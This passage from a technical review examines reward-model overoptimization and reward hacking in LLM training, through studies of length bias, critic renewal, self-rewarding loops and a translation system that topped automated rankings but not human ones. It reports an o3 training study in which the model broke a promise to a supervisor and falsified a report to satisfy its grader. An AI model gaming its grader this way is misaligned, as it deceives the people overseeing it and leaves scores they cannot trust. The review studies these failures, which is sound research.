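|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
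| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in the critic's score came from longer outputs. In all three cases, a reward that didn't depend on content did about as well as the learned critic.

The judges in this experiment were language models, which may be biased towards long answers, but that bias doesn't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to be more descriptive. Longer answers can also contain more useful information, so not all of the gain from length is due to error in the critic.

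The preference for length starts with the human data. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that length no longer helped predict the choice, the critic's accuracy on new pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. This suggests that the original critic had learned little from people's choices beyond their tendency to pick the longer answer. Stronger KL penalties and direct penalties on length usually shortened the trained models' answers, but these models also had lower critic scores than those trained with ordinary PPO.

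Researchers have had more success correcting evaluations. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from which summarisers were compared and the relative length of their summaries, then used it to estimate the result at equal length. Length explained about a third of their larger trained model's advantage over the supervised one.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies a similar correction to AlpacaEval, a widely used test in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a fixed baseline's. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. The corrected ranking is therefore closer to human opinion, although this is better evidence about differences between models than about small changes between rounds.

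Length-controlled win rates only partly correct for length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long the researchers told it to make its answers. Length is also not the only problem. In the experiments with DPO-like methods, adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

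### Essays revised without any fine-tuning

Scores and human ratings can also diverge when the generator's parameters never change. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of the model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy, the author, rewrote it. Five revisions produced six versions of each essay, counting the original.

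The researchers hired 23 annotators with humanities backgrounds, who used the same scoring guide as the judge. Three of them graded each version, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence. When GPT-3.5 played both roles, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores. In the last revision, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which both sets of scores kept rising. For depth, detail and style, human scores levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few.

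Pan and colleagues varied how much of the earlier exchange each copy was given. The gap appeared when the judge and the author got the same number of previous rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When one copy got three rounds and the other got one, the gap was not statistically significant, although with so few essays the study could have missed a modest difference. The gap was also smaller with GPT-4, whose later revisions received rising scores from people as well.

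The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 to score the same essays one at a time, without the earlier exchange, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflated scores therefore came mainly from judging within the shared conversation. In methods such as ReST, the critic scores each output separately, so this cause of inflation is absent and the experiment is limited as evidence about fine-tuning on selected outputs. The same problem could return in systems where an LLM judge sees its own earlier advice and then grades the result.

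### When the generator acts on what it expects the grader to reward

In the studies so far, training makes high-scoring outputs more likely without the generator needing any knowledge of the critic. Gao and colleagues mention that a model could also manipulate its critic deliberately, but they thought their own models were too weak to do this.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a related tendency in a much stronger model. They studied four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. A model that acts to satisfy its grader and one that acts to satisfy its developers behave identically whenever the grader and developers agree. To tell the two apart, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents stating that the grader rewards one thing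 and OpenAI's leadership wants another, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows which preference has more influence.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
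|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the early model's rate by 16 percentage points and the late model's by 78. A second test, which involved falsifying a report, gave a similar result.

The researchers also used harmless differences in coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later models more often followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with those of users or leadership, or with a fictional EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later models had simply become better at absorbing the documents. The trend was weaker on some tasks than on others.

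This is good evidence of a change during one training run, but it comes from a single family of models and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues did not collect human ratings of ordinary outputs, so the results don't show that people liked the later models' work less. They do show that a model can score highly by doing what the grader is expected to reward, even when users or developers want something else. Ratings would not reveal this behavior if they were collected on tasks where the grader rewards what users and developers want.

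### Stopping before the peak

Defenders of automated critics reply that sensible developers don't train this far. The garbled summaries came from a model that had moved more than ten times as far from its starting point as the models whose summaries people liked. A KL penalty, a limit on the number of rounds, or early stopping can keep a generator on the rising part of the curve. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as early stopping and didn't improve the score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

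Their formulas also show that stopping early loses less of the gain than continuing too long. In the curve for reinforcement learning, a generator that stops at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence gets 85% of the maximum gain, while one that continues to four times the peak's KL divergence keeps only 61%. For best-of-n, the figures are 75% and zero. Developers therefore don't have to find the peak exactly, and those who are unsure should stop early.

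They still need a rough idea of where the peak is, and they can't get it from the critic's score, which rises both before and after the peak. A fixed KL limit is also unreliable. Best-of-n needs far less KL divergence than PPO for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one would be wrong for the other. The peak also depends on the critic. In the earlier example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moved the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats, and nobody can estimate β without gold scores. A larger reward model can supply these scores cheaply, but it will miss any errors it shares with the critic.

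The remaining option is human ratings, which may not be needed at every stage of training. Each curve has only two unknown constants, so ratings at a few early stages could in principle predict the peak, much as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n results up to 6 nats predicted those up to 10. No one has shown that this works with human raters, whose judgments are far noisier than a gold model's scores. A simpler check is to have people compare each new version with the previous one, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat, and stop training when they no longer prefer the new one.

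## The view that the critic must be renewed between rounds

Stiennon and colleagues' garbled summaries came from a generator whose outputs had become very different from the reward model's training data. Supporters of the third view think this kind of mismatch is the main reason late rounds go wrong. If they are right, developers can continue past the peak by collecting judgments of the generator's current outputs and retraining the critic on them.

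The earlier example with three possible answers shows why this could work. The critic's main mistake is to score the flawed answer C above the good answer B. At the start, only 8% of random pairs of outputs contain one B and one C, so raters rarely see the comparison that would reveal the mistake. That share rises to 30% after one round and 41% after two. If the developers retrain the critic after the first round and its scores then equal the human values, the human mean rises from 0.56 to 0.73 in the second round and 0.85 in the third, instead of falling as it did with the fixed critic.

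In the example, people provide the new labels. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training on human feedback, describes repeated human labelling as effective but expensive and slow. Several newer methods therefore aim to renew the critic without further human judgments.

### Fresh human comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant through repeated rounds of human feedback. The researchers had found that their reward models became less reliable at higher scores, and they attributed this to a shortage of training data there. They trained the best generator they could, asked crowdworkers to compare its answers, and added these comparisons to the old ones. They trained new reward models and generators on the enlarged dataset, then repeated the process.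 Because reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied, they collected comparisons of answers from several saved versions at once.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting model to one trained without the new comparisons, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers removed both advantages in a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter models. One model's critic learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of outputs from models that had not been through reinforcement learning. The other model's critic learned from the same number, split equally among that source, best-of-n outputs, and outputs from the repeated rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model whose critic learned from the mixed data.

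This is strong evidence that comparisons of better outputs make a better critic, since people did the judging and both critics had the same number of labels. It is weaker evidence for repeated rounds, because a third of the mixed data came from best-of-n sampling, which doesn't require retraining the generator. The rounds may therefore account for only part of the improvement.

Renewing the critic did not make it fully reliable either. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of test comparisons from the original source, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling, and 67% of those from the repeated rounds. Two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. Crowdworkers' ratings of the models during training also did not match the reward model's predictions.

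New labels help only if crowdworkers are asked the right question. For harmlessness, crowdworkers had tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful of two responses. The critic could learn from these labels what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request would look like. Earlier in the project, many models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as advising users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Bai, Jones and colleagues partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and proposed asking crowdworkers to mark the best response instead of the more harmful one.

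### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the rounds separately, using a gold reward model in place of people. Their generator had 410 million parameters, their critics 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. In each round, the current generator wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. The researchers trained a new critic on these choices, then trained the generator against that critic with 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four rounds, repeated most set-ups with eight random seeds, and measured the gold score on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps.

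In the first round, the gold score collapsed to negative values once the generator's KL divergence exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, as long as each round restarted the generator from its original supervised version. The gap between the proxy and gold scores also narrowed with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

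The researchers also compared the distributions of critic scores and gold scores, since two sets of scores can have the same average but differ on the highest-scoring outputs. In every round, the two distributions became more alike at first, then diverged again as the generator changed further. A critic can therefore go out of date during the round it was trained for, so developers who renew it still need to limit how much the generator changes in each round.

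They trained the critic on all the comparisons so far, on only the latest 1,000, or on 1,000 sampled from all rounds. Pooling all of them worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, but by the fourth round the pooled critic had about 4,000 comparisons. The sample from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest 1,000, so the advantage of pooling probably comes mostly from the amount of data. Even the critic trained on only the latest 1,000 prevented the collapse seen with the first-round critic, which had just as many comparisons, so fresh comparisons helped without any increase in the number of labels.

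Developers could instead keep the old critics and combine them with the new one. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the critics' scores, averaging their parameters, and using the lowest score any of them gave. Using the lowest score should make exploitation harder, because an output has to score well with every critic. With the smallest critics, the two kinds of averaging worked about as well as using the newest critic alone. With 160-million-parameter critics, averaging the scores and using the lowest score both improved substantially and came close to the results of pooling the data.

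The generator's starting point had the largest effect. Restarting it from the supervised model in every round was safest. When training continued from the latest generator, the model overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then its outputs had lost much of their variety, so even a better critic had fewer distinct outputs to choose from.

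A compromise was to start each round from

(1 − η) × previous starting parameters + η × previous trained parameters

where η is between 0 and 1. This gave steady improvement on average, but it did not rescue the most badly overoptimized runs. Restarting also has a cost. The generator has to learn everything again in each round, and the only thing that carries over is what the critic has learned from the accumulated comparisons.

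Repeated retraining may never produce a stable critic, meaning one that stays the same when it is retrained on the outputs of a generator optimised against it. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady convergence to a stable critic, but one of its conditions is that a small change in the critic causes only a small change in the generator's outputs. PPO generally doesn't meet this condition.

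The experiment is good evidence that fresh labels reduce overoptimization, but its models were very small and its simulated rater always made the same choice when shown the same pair. Real raters often disagree, probably more often when the outputs are good, so people might need to make many more than 1,000 comparisons per round to achieve the same effect.

### One model as writer and judge

The easiest source of new labels is the generator itself. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model, Llama 2 70B, both to write answers and to judge them. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them from 0 to 5 against a list of criteria, averaging three attempts at each score. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. The updated model did both jobs in the next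 round, so any improvement in its judgment would carry over.

The loop began with a lot of human data. The model first learned from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, the researchers had a model score answers that people had ranked, and kept only the evaluations that agreed with the human order. A separate, fixed Llama 2-Chat model, which Meta had trained on human comparisons, wrote the new prompts. The researchers decided when to stop training by having Anthropic's Claude 2 compare saved versions of the model.

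The table shows the results after the supervised stage and after each of the two rounds of self-judgment. The win rates come from GPT-4's judgments, and the last column shows how often the model ranked a pair of answers in the same order as people did.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average length in characters | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
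| After one round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers more than doubled in length, and GPT-4's verdicts were not adjusted for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain.

Three of the authors also compared each model's answers to 50 prompts with those of a supervised baseline, without knowing which was which, and the majority decided. The later models had larger advantages over the baseline. That is encouraging, but with 50 prompts a win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the two rounds were not compared directly. The raters may also have preferred longer answers.

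Most of the improvement in judging came from training on the human-ranked examples, which raised the model's agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-judgment added only another 3 points. The test also used answers from an existing human-ranked dataset, not the generator's new outputs, which a renewed critic most needs to judge well.

Yuan and colleagues report that training on pairs of chosen and rejected answers helped, while adding only the answers that the same judge scored highly, a method similar to ReST, did not.

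*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tries to improve the judge directly. In a third role, the model compares two of its own judgments of the same answer and chooses the more accurate one. DPO then trains it on pairs of judgments as well as pairs of answers. The method focuses on answers whose scores vary widely, because there is most to learn from them.

It also corrects for length by treating the shortest of the answers that score close to the best as the preferred output, and the longest of those that score close to the worst as the rejected output. The next table compares the full method with a version that uses the same length rule but doesn't train the judge directly. Both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct after brief training on human-ranked judging examples. The figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge.

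| Rounds | With judge training | Without judge training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 27.9% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 34.9% |
| 4 | 39.4% | 35.5% |

Average length stayed near 2,000 characters throughout, so these gains are more convincing than the earlier ones. The length rule added outside information, since the researchers already knew that judges favour long answers and the loop had not corrected this by itself. The model favoured longer text even when comparing judgments, and the researchers had to filter out the longest judgments.

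The value of training the judge is less clear. Its advantage shrank to 0.6 points after the third round and grew to 4.0 after the fourth, although the method trained the judge directly only in the first two rounds. The effect may have been delayed, or differences between runs may explain some of it.

### Critics that label their own training data

A separate reward model can also generate new labels for itself. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), the critic first learns from 15% of a human-labelled dataset. It then scores the remaining pairs without seeing the human choices, and trains on the ones it is most confident about. At first it uses pairs in which one answer looks clearly good and the other clearly bad. Later it uses pairs in which both answers may be good or both bad, but its scores for them still differ widely.

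Llama 3 8B's accuracy on Anthropic's dialogue data rose from 56.9% to 68.6%, close to the 70.5% it reached with all the human labels. The gain averaged 7.9 points across models and datasets. This can work because a critic tends to be more accurate when it is confident. But a consistent bias can also make a critic confident, and then the new labels repeat the mistake.

Huang and colleagues' proof of improvement assumes that the first critic is right more than half the time, and that the labels it is confident about are also right more than half the time. The second assumption is too weak to guarantee progress, because a critic that is already 70% accurate would improve little from training on labels that are 60% accurate.

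The critic learned from answers already in the datasets. The researchers used the finished critic to train a generator but did not retrain the critic on that generator's outputs, because PPO required too much compute. Their results show that a small number of human labels can help a great deal, but not that a critic can stay accurate without new labels as the generator changes.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, retrain the critic on new outputs. They assume that the updated generator writes better answers than its predecessor, so for each prompt they label the new answer as preferred and the old one as rejected, then train the critic on these pairs. They remove pairs in which the current critic scores the old answer much higher, and they use the same critic to decide which saved version of the generator to keep.

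This assumes the very thing that critics of late rounds dispute, and a short calculation shows how serious the problem is. Suppose that a round of selection multiplies each output's probability by e^r, as in the large-K theory. Now take the pairs in which one answer is y and the other is z. The ratio of pairs in which y is the newer answer to pairs in which z is the newer answer is

[p_new(y) × p_old(z)] / [p_new(z) × p_old(y)] = e^(r(y) − r(z))

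These are the same odds that the old critic gave to y over z. A Bradley–Terry critic trained on the pairs would relearn the old critic's scores. In the three-answer example, it would still give C a 73% probability of being preferred to B, although people prefer B. With DPO in place of simple selection, the scores might change in scale but not in order.

Any real improvement must therefore come from something this idealised model leaves out. The generator may encode information that the critic lacks, or training may generalise in useful ways. Shi and colleagues found some evidence for this. Their critic's accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test for reward models, rose from 86.4% to 95.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly, from 99.4% to 98.2%.

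The generator, which started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also improved. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after one update and 54.1% after two. Three rounds of DPO with the original critic reached only 47.2%, even though that generator trained on more prompts. Mistral 7B, a different model, also did better with the renewed critic, reaching 46.8% instead of 42.0%. GPT-4 judged all these comparisons, so the win rates could reflect biases it shares with the critic. The human information in this loop is what the original reward model had learned before the loop began. The researchers warn that overoptimization may return if the rounds continue indefinitely.

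*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a critic and generator updated together can settle into a new form of reward hacking that neither detects. It also reports that rewards generated entirely by the model often fail to produce a reliable judge without human preference data.

### Advice that changes with the generator

More recent work also renews critics that write advice. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter critic to suggest improvements to a generator of the same size, Qwen3-8B. Whether advice is useful depends on the generator, because a suggestion may be too difficult for an early version to follow and unnecessary for a later one.

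In each round, the critic wrote four critiques of a first draft, and the generator revised the draft once for each critique. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, judged whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, and whether that part of the answer improved. GRPO trained the critic on these scores. DPO then trained the generator to prefer revisions to first drafts, using only revisions that a judge considered better.

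After three rounds, the generator scored 76.7 on WritingBench, an automated test of writing, up from 72.3 at the start. A generator whose critic had been trained in a single stage scored 76.0. Three students then compared answers to 50 of the test's prompts without knowing which model had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the three-round model on 36 prompts and the single-stage model on 5, with 8 ties.

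That is a large difference for only 50 prompts, and it is the best human evidence here for renewal without new human labels. But the three-round generator also trained on drafts from its own latest version, while the single-stage generator used only drafts from the starting model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of renewing the critic. Refreshing the drafts can bring large gains by itself, as it did in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. A fairer test would refresh the drafts in both cases and renew the critic in only one.

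The loop also did not renew the 120-billion-parameter judge, the part of its critic that supplied the outside information, so any bias in the judge could influence all three rounds. Whether such a judge is good enough depends partly on how well stronger fixed critics work.

### A judge that checks its own reasoning

In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) removed the outside judge from the reward as well. Their model marks an answer against a rubric and explains its reasoning. A copy of the same model then scores that reasoning from 0 to 4, and the score is the reward for reinforcement learning. After every training step, the copy receives the latest parameters.

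In the first version of the method, the judge and the checker both answered yes or no, and training made the model more likely to say yes in both roles. The reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, but accuracy stayed at about 73%. When the checker gave a numerical score instead, the reward and accuracy rose together.

People had verified the correct labels for a validation set of 100 prompts, which the researchers used only to decide when to stop. Their stopping score was

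V = [A + 2 × (1 − e)] / 3

where A is the judge's accuracy and e is the checker's average error as a fraction of its scale. The error counts double because training depends on the difference between two of the checker's scores, and both can be wrong.

The table, which gives figures for Qwen3.5-9B, shows why they needed it. HealthBench measures agreement with physicians, and CheckEval measures correlation with human ratings of summaries.

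| Stage | Accuracy on difficult validation items | HealthBench | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.8% | 82.5% | 0.422 |
| Chosen stopping point | 73.7% | 85.9% | 0.441 |
| End of training | 75.9% | 82.9% | 0.345 |

Accuracy on the difficult validation items kept rising after the stopping point, but performance on the other tests fell. By the end, the judge agreed less with human ratings of summaries than it had before training. Even a test with human-verified labels can therefore be misleading if it covers too narrow a range of tasks.

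Renewing the critic usually helped. With a critic frozen at the start, accuracy on the difficult items peaked at 62.7%, and HealthBench accuracy fell to 76.0% by the end of training. On CheckEval, however, the frozen critic did slightly better than the renewed one.

Liu and colleagues trained the judge on answers from a fixed pool of 16 models, so it did not have to keep up with a generator that changed in response to its scores. They later used it to label training pairs for Qwen3.6-27B, which improved slightly on three tests. This result shows that the judge is useful for at least one round, but not that it would stay accurate over several.

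### What the theory of self-rewarding proves

In all these methods, some information enters from outside the loop, whether through earlier human labels, another model or a stopping test. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a loop that has none. Their reward is the model's own log-probability,

r(y) = log π(y | x)

so the model receives a higher reward for an answer it already considers more likely. Each round raises the average reward while a KL penalty with weight β keeps the model near its previous version. With exact training, every probability is raised to the power 1 + 1/β, and the results are scaled to sum to one.

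Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. The wrong answer's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96% over three rounds. If the right answer had started with 60%, its share would have risen in the same way.

The main theorem is about this growing confidence. Let y* be the answer that the model considers most likely after T rounds. The theorem limits the share of prompts for which y* still has a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

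[1 / (γδ√n)] × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here n is the number of training examples per round, and c is the lowest probability the model ever assigns to its most likely answer. The log-probability of the most likely answer always exceeds that of the second most likely by at least γ. The result depends on the starting model through κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the probability of that model's most likely answer, which is large when the model assigns low probability even to that answer.

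If a model's most likely answers start with a probability of 0.01 (so κ₀ is 100), c is 0.01 and n is 10,000, the first term in the second bracket stays at 10, while the second falls from 10 after one round to 3.0 after two and 0.9 after three. Within a few rounds, a model that started out unsure therefore becomes confident almost as reliably as one that started out confident. Fu and colleagues also prove that a single round can't guarantee this when the starting model is very unsure and there are few examples.

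The theorem does not refer to human preferences, or even to correct answers. Under its definition, the model that assigns 96% probability to the wrong answer is a success if δ is larger than 0.04. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". People benefit only when the model's most likely answer is better than its typical one. This is plausible for a mathematics problem with one correct result and errors scattered across many wrong ones, but the theorem does not prove or require it.

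The theorem also describes a different reward from the one Yuan and colleagues used, in which the model wrote out an assessment and gave a score. Every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability or leaves it unchanged, so the theorem's reward would tend to favour short answers, but in their experiment the answers more than doubled in length. This problem does not arise in the theory, which gives all outputs the same length, but it is hard to see how the theory explains those results.

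Related rewards are used in practice. *Co-RL* (2026) describes a method that samples several answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the majority, and warns that such rewards can reinforce a model's biases, make its responses less varied or cause training to collapse. When Liu and colleagues tried a majority reward for their rubric judge, the judge's accuracy on the difficult validation items rose from 60.8% to 65.3%, then fell to 56.5% by the end of training.

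## Whether human ratings rise with the score: evidence from translation

Translation is a good place to check whether people agree with a critic's scores. Raters can compare each output with a source text, so they can point to a mistranslated word rather than give only a general impression. The automated metrics are strong, since many were trained on large collections of human ratings. Human rating is also routine in the field. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a competition in which people judge translations from dozens of systems.

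### Human ratings of ReST

Gulcehre and colleagues had people rate translations from several of the ReST models. Raters saw a source sentence with two translations, one from the supervised starting model and one from a ReST variant, and scored each from 0 to 6. A variant's gain is its average score minus the supervised model's. No rater compared two variants directly, but their gains can be compared because each was measured against the same supervised model.

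Every variant beat the starting model significantly, but the order of the variants by gain in human ratings differed from their order by critic score. Human ratings were highest after one Grow step, even though a second Grow step raised the critic's score further.

This is one of the few results that use human ratings to compare rounds. The models from the second round still beat the starting model, so a comparison with that model alone would not have shown the later loss. The evidence for that loss is weaker than for the overall gain. Gulcehre and colleagues call the advantage over the starting model significant, but they make no such claim about the differences between variants, and they ran only two Grow steps.

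The critic's score was also a poor guide near the top of its range. Three Improve steps combined with best-of-200 sampling produced translations that reached the critic's maximum score, above the human reference translations. Once translations reach the maximum, the score can't reflect further improvement or show which of two translations people would prefer.

One variant that did well with raters was B-VMPO, which replaces the log loss with a reinforcement learning loss and adds the penalty

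λ × KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where π₀ is the supervised starting model. The penalty grows when the new generator stops producing translations that the starting model often produced. Gulcehre and colleagues credit this penalty, together with a learned value function that predicts the final score from a partial translation, with preventing overfitting to the critic. They did not test the two parts separately. They also lowered λ from 1 to 0.00001 during training, so the penalty had almost disappeared by the end. The result is encouraging for KL penalties, but it doesn't show that the penalty made the difference.

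### Two explanations for the mismatch

Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the critic becomes less accurate as the generator moves away from its starting point, which is also the usual argument for updating the critic between rounds. They did not test this, for example by measuring how well the critic agreed with raters after each Grow step.

Another possible cause, suggested by the researchers' own data, is that the critic scored bad translations unreliably. Among translations that people rated 3 or lower, its scores varied widely, both for the starting model and for ReST. The researchers think this happened because the critic was trained mostly on good translations. They also found that repeating a sentence sometimes raised its score, whatever its original quality. These faults can lead training to favor bad translations even if the generator changes little.

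An invented example shows how. Suppose that 80% of a generator's translations are good and 20% are bad. The critic's scores for the good ones average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its scores for the bad ones average 0.60, but with a standard deviation of 0.20. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, the filter has this effect:

| Threshold | Share of accepted translations that are bad |
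|---|---|
| none | 20% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 71% |

A moderate threshold removes most of the bad translations, but raising it much further increases their share of those that remain, because few good translations score that high and the critic's largest errors are all on bad ones. The earlier argument that random error can't make quality fall assumed that errors were equally large for all outputs, which does not seem to have been true of this critic.

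ReST's thresholds went as high as 0.99, so this could have happened, but nobody has checked. If the generator has moved too far, the critic needs judgments of the generator's latest outputs. If the critic was always unreliable on bad translations, lowering the threshold or adding more bad translations to its original training data might be enough. Raters could help distinguish these explanations by scoring samples of the translations accepted at each threshold in each round.

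### Two rankings at WMT25

The 2025 conference, WMT25, provides a larger comparison between automated scores and human ratings. The organizers evaluated 60 systems, 36 of them from participating teams. They ranked the systems automatically, then used that ranking to choose about 18 for human rating in each of 16 language pairs.

The automated ranking, AutoRank, gave equal weight to five scores for most language pairs. Three came from the neural metrics XCOMET-XL, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL, and two from the LLM judges GPT-4.1 and Command A, using a prompt called GEMBA-ESA. The organizers rescaled the combined score so that the best system received 1.

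For the human ranking, annotators, most of them professional translators or linguists, marked minor and major errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. For English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, the organizers instead calculated the score from the number and severity of the errors, so the best possible score was zero.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in the automated ranking for every language pair except English–Bhojpuri. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), which appeared before the human results, presented this as first place in 30 of 31 language pairs. Human annotators placed the model considerably lower, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). In 14 of the 16 pairs with human ratings, at least one other system was significantly better.

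The table shows some of these pairs. Systems share a range of ranks when the difference between them is not significant. For every pair shown except Italian, a professional human translation is ranked alongside the systems.

| From English to | Automated rank | Human rank | Human score | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1 | 1–3 | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
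| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The automated ranking overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT by placing it first in almost every language pair, but the system was still strong. It was the best of the smaller open models in 10 pairs and often came second or third overall, behind much larger models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate check of 40 English–Serbian documents, a translation researcher found it comparable to GPT-4.1 and to the human translation, but clearly behind Gemini.

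The Arabic result has a more specific cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic when the task was to write Egyptian Arabic, and Kocmi and colleagues note that metrics would probably miss this because they usually aren't given the target language. One commercial translation service with no known connection to these metrics scored only 1.7, so a system can make this mistake without being trained on metrics. But a generator can't learn to use Egyptian Arabic from a critic that doesn't distinguish it from Modern Standard Arabic.

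### When the critic resembles the test

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe how they trained the system. After fine-tuning it on translations, they used GRPO with the reward

r = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × XCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek

where the last term is a score from DeepSeek-V3 acting as an LLM judge. The trained model then wrote five candidate translations of each source text, and a second model chose one or combined them. That second model had trained on the same reward, so the same critic influenced the result twice. The GRPO loss included a KL penalty, which evidently did not prevent the gap between the two rankings.

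The reward overlapped heavily with AutoRank. According to the WMT25 organizers, Zheng and colleagues used XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of one of the five ranking metrics, and gave DeepSeek-V3 the same kind of GEMBA prompt that AutoRank used with other judges. The organizers suggest that training on this reward may explain why the system ranked so much higher in AutoRank than in the human evaluation.

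The scores on individual metrics support this explanation. The next table shows English–Czech results for two general-purpose models and the three systems with the highest XCOMET-XL scores among those that people rated.

| System | XCOMET-XL | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 69.9 | 66.1 |
| GemTrans | 0.596 | 81.8 | 73.2 |
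| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.565 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

XCOMET-XL ranked Laniqo second, but human raters ranked it near the bottom. Across all 19 systems that people rated for this pair, the rank correlation with human scores was about 0.95 for GPT-4.1 as judge and 0.40 for XCOMET-XL. For Egyptian Arabic, the correlation was 0.75 for GPT-4.1 and −0.56 for XCOMET-XL, so systems with higher XCOMET-XL scores tended to have lower human scores.

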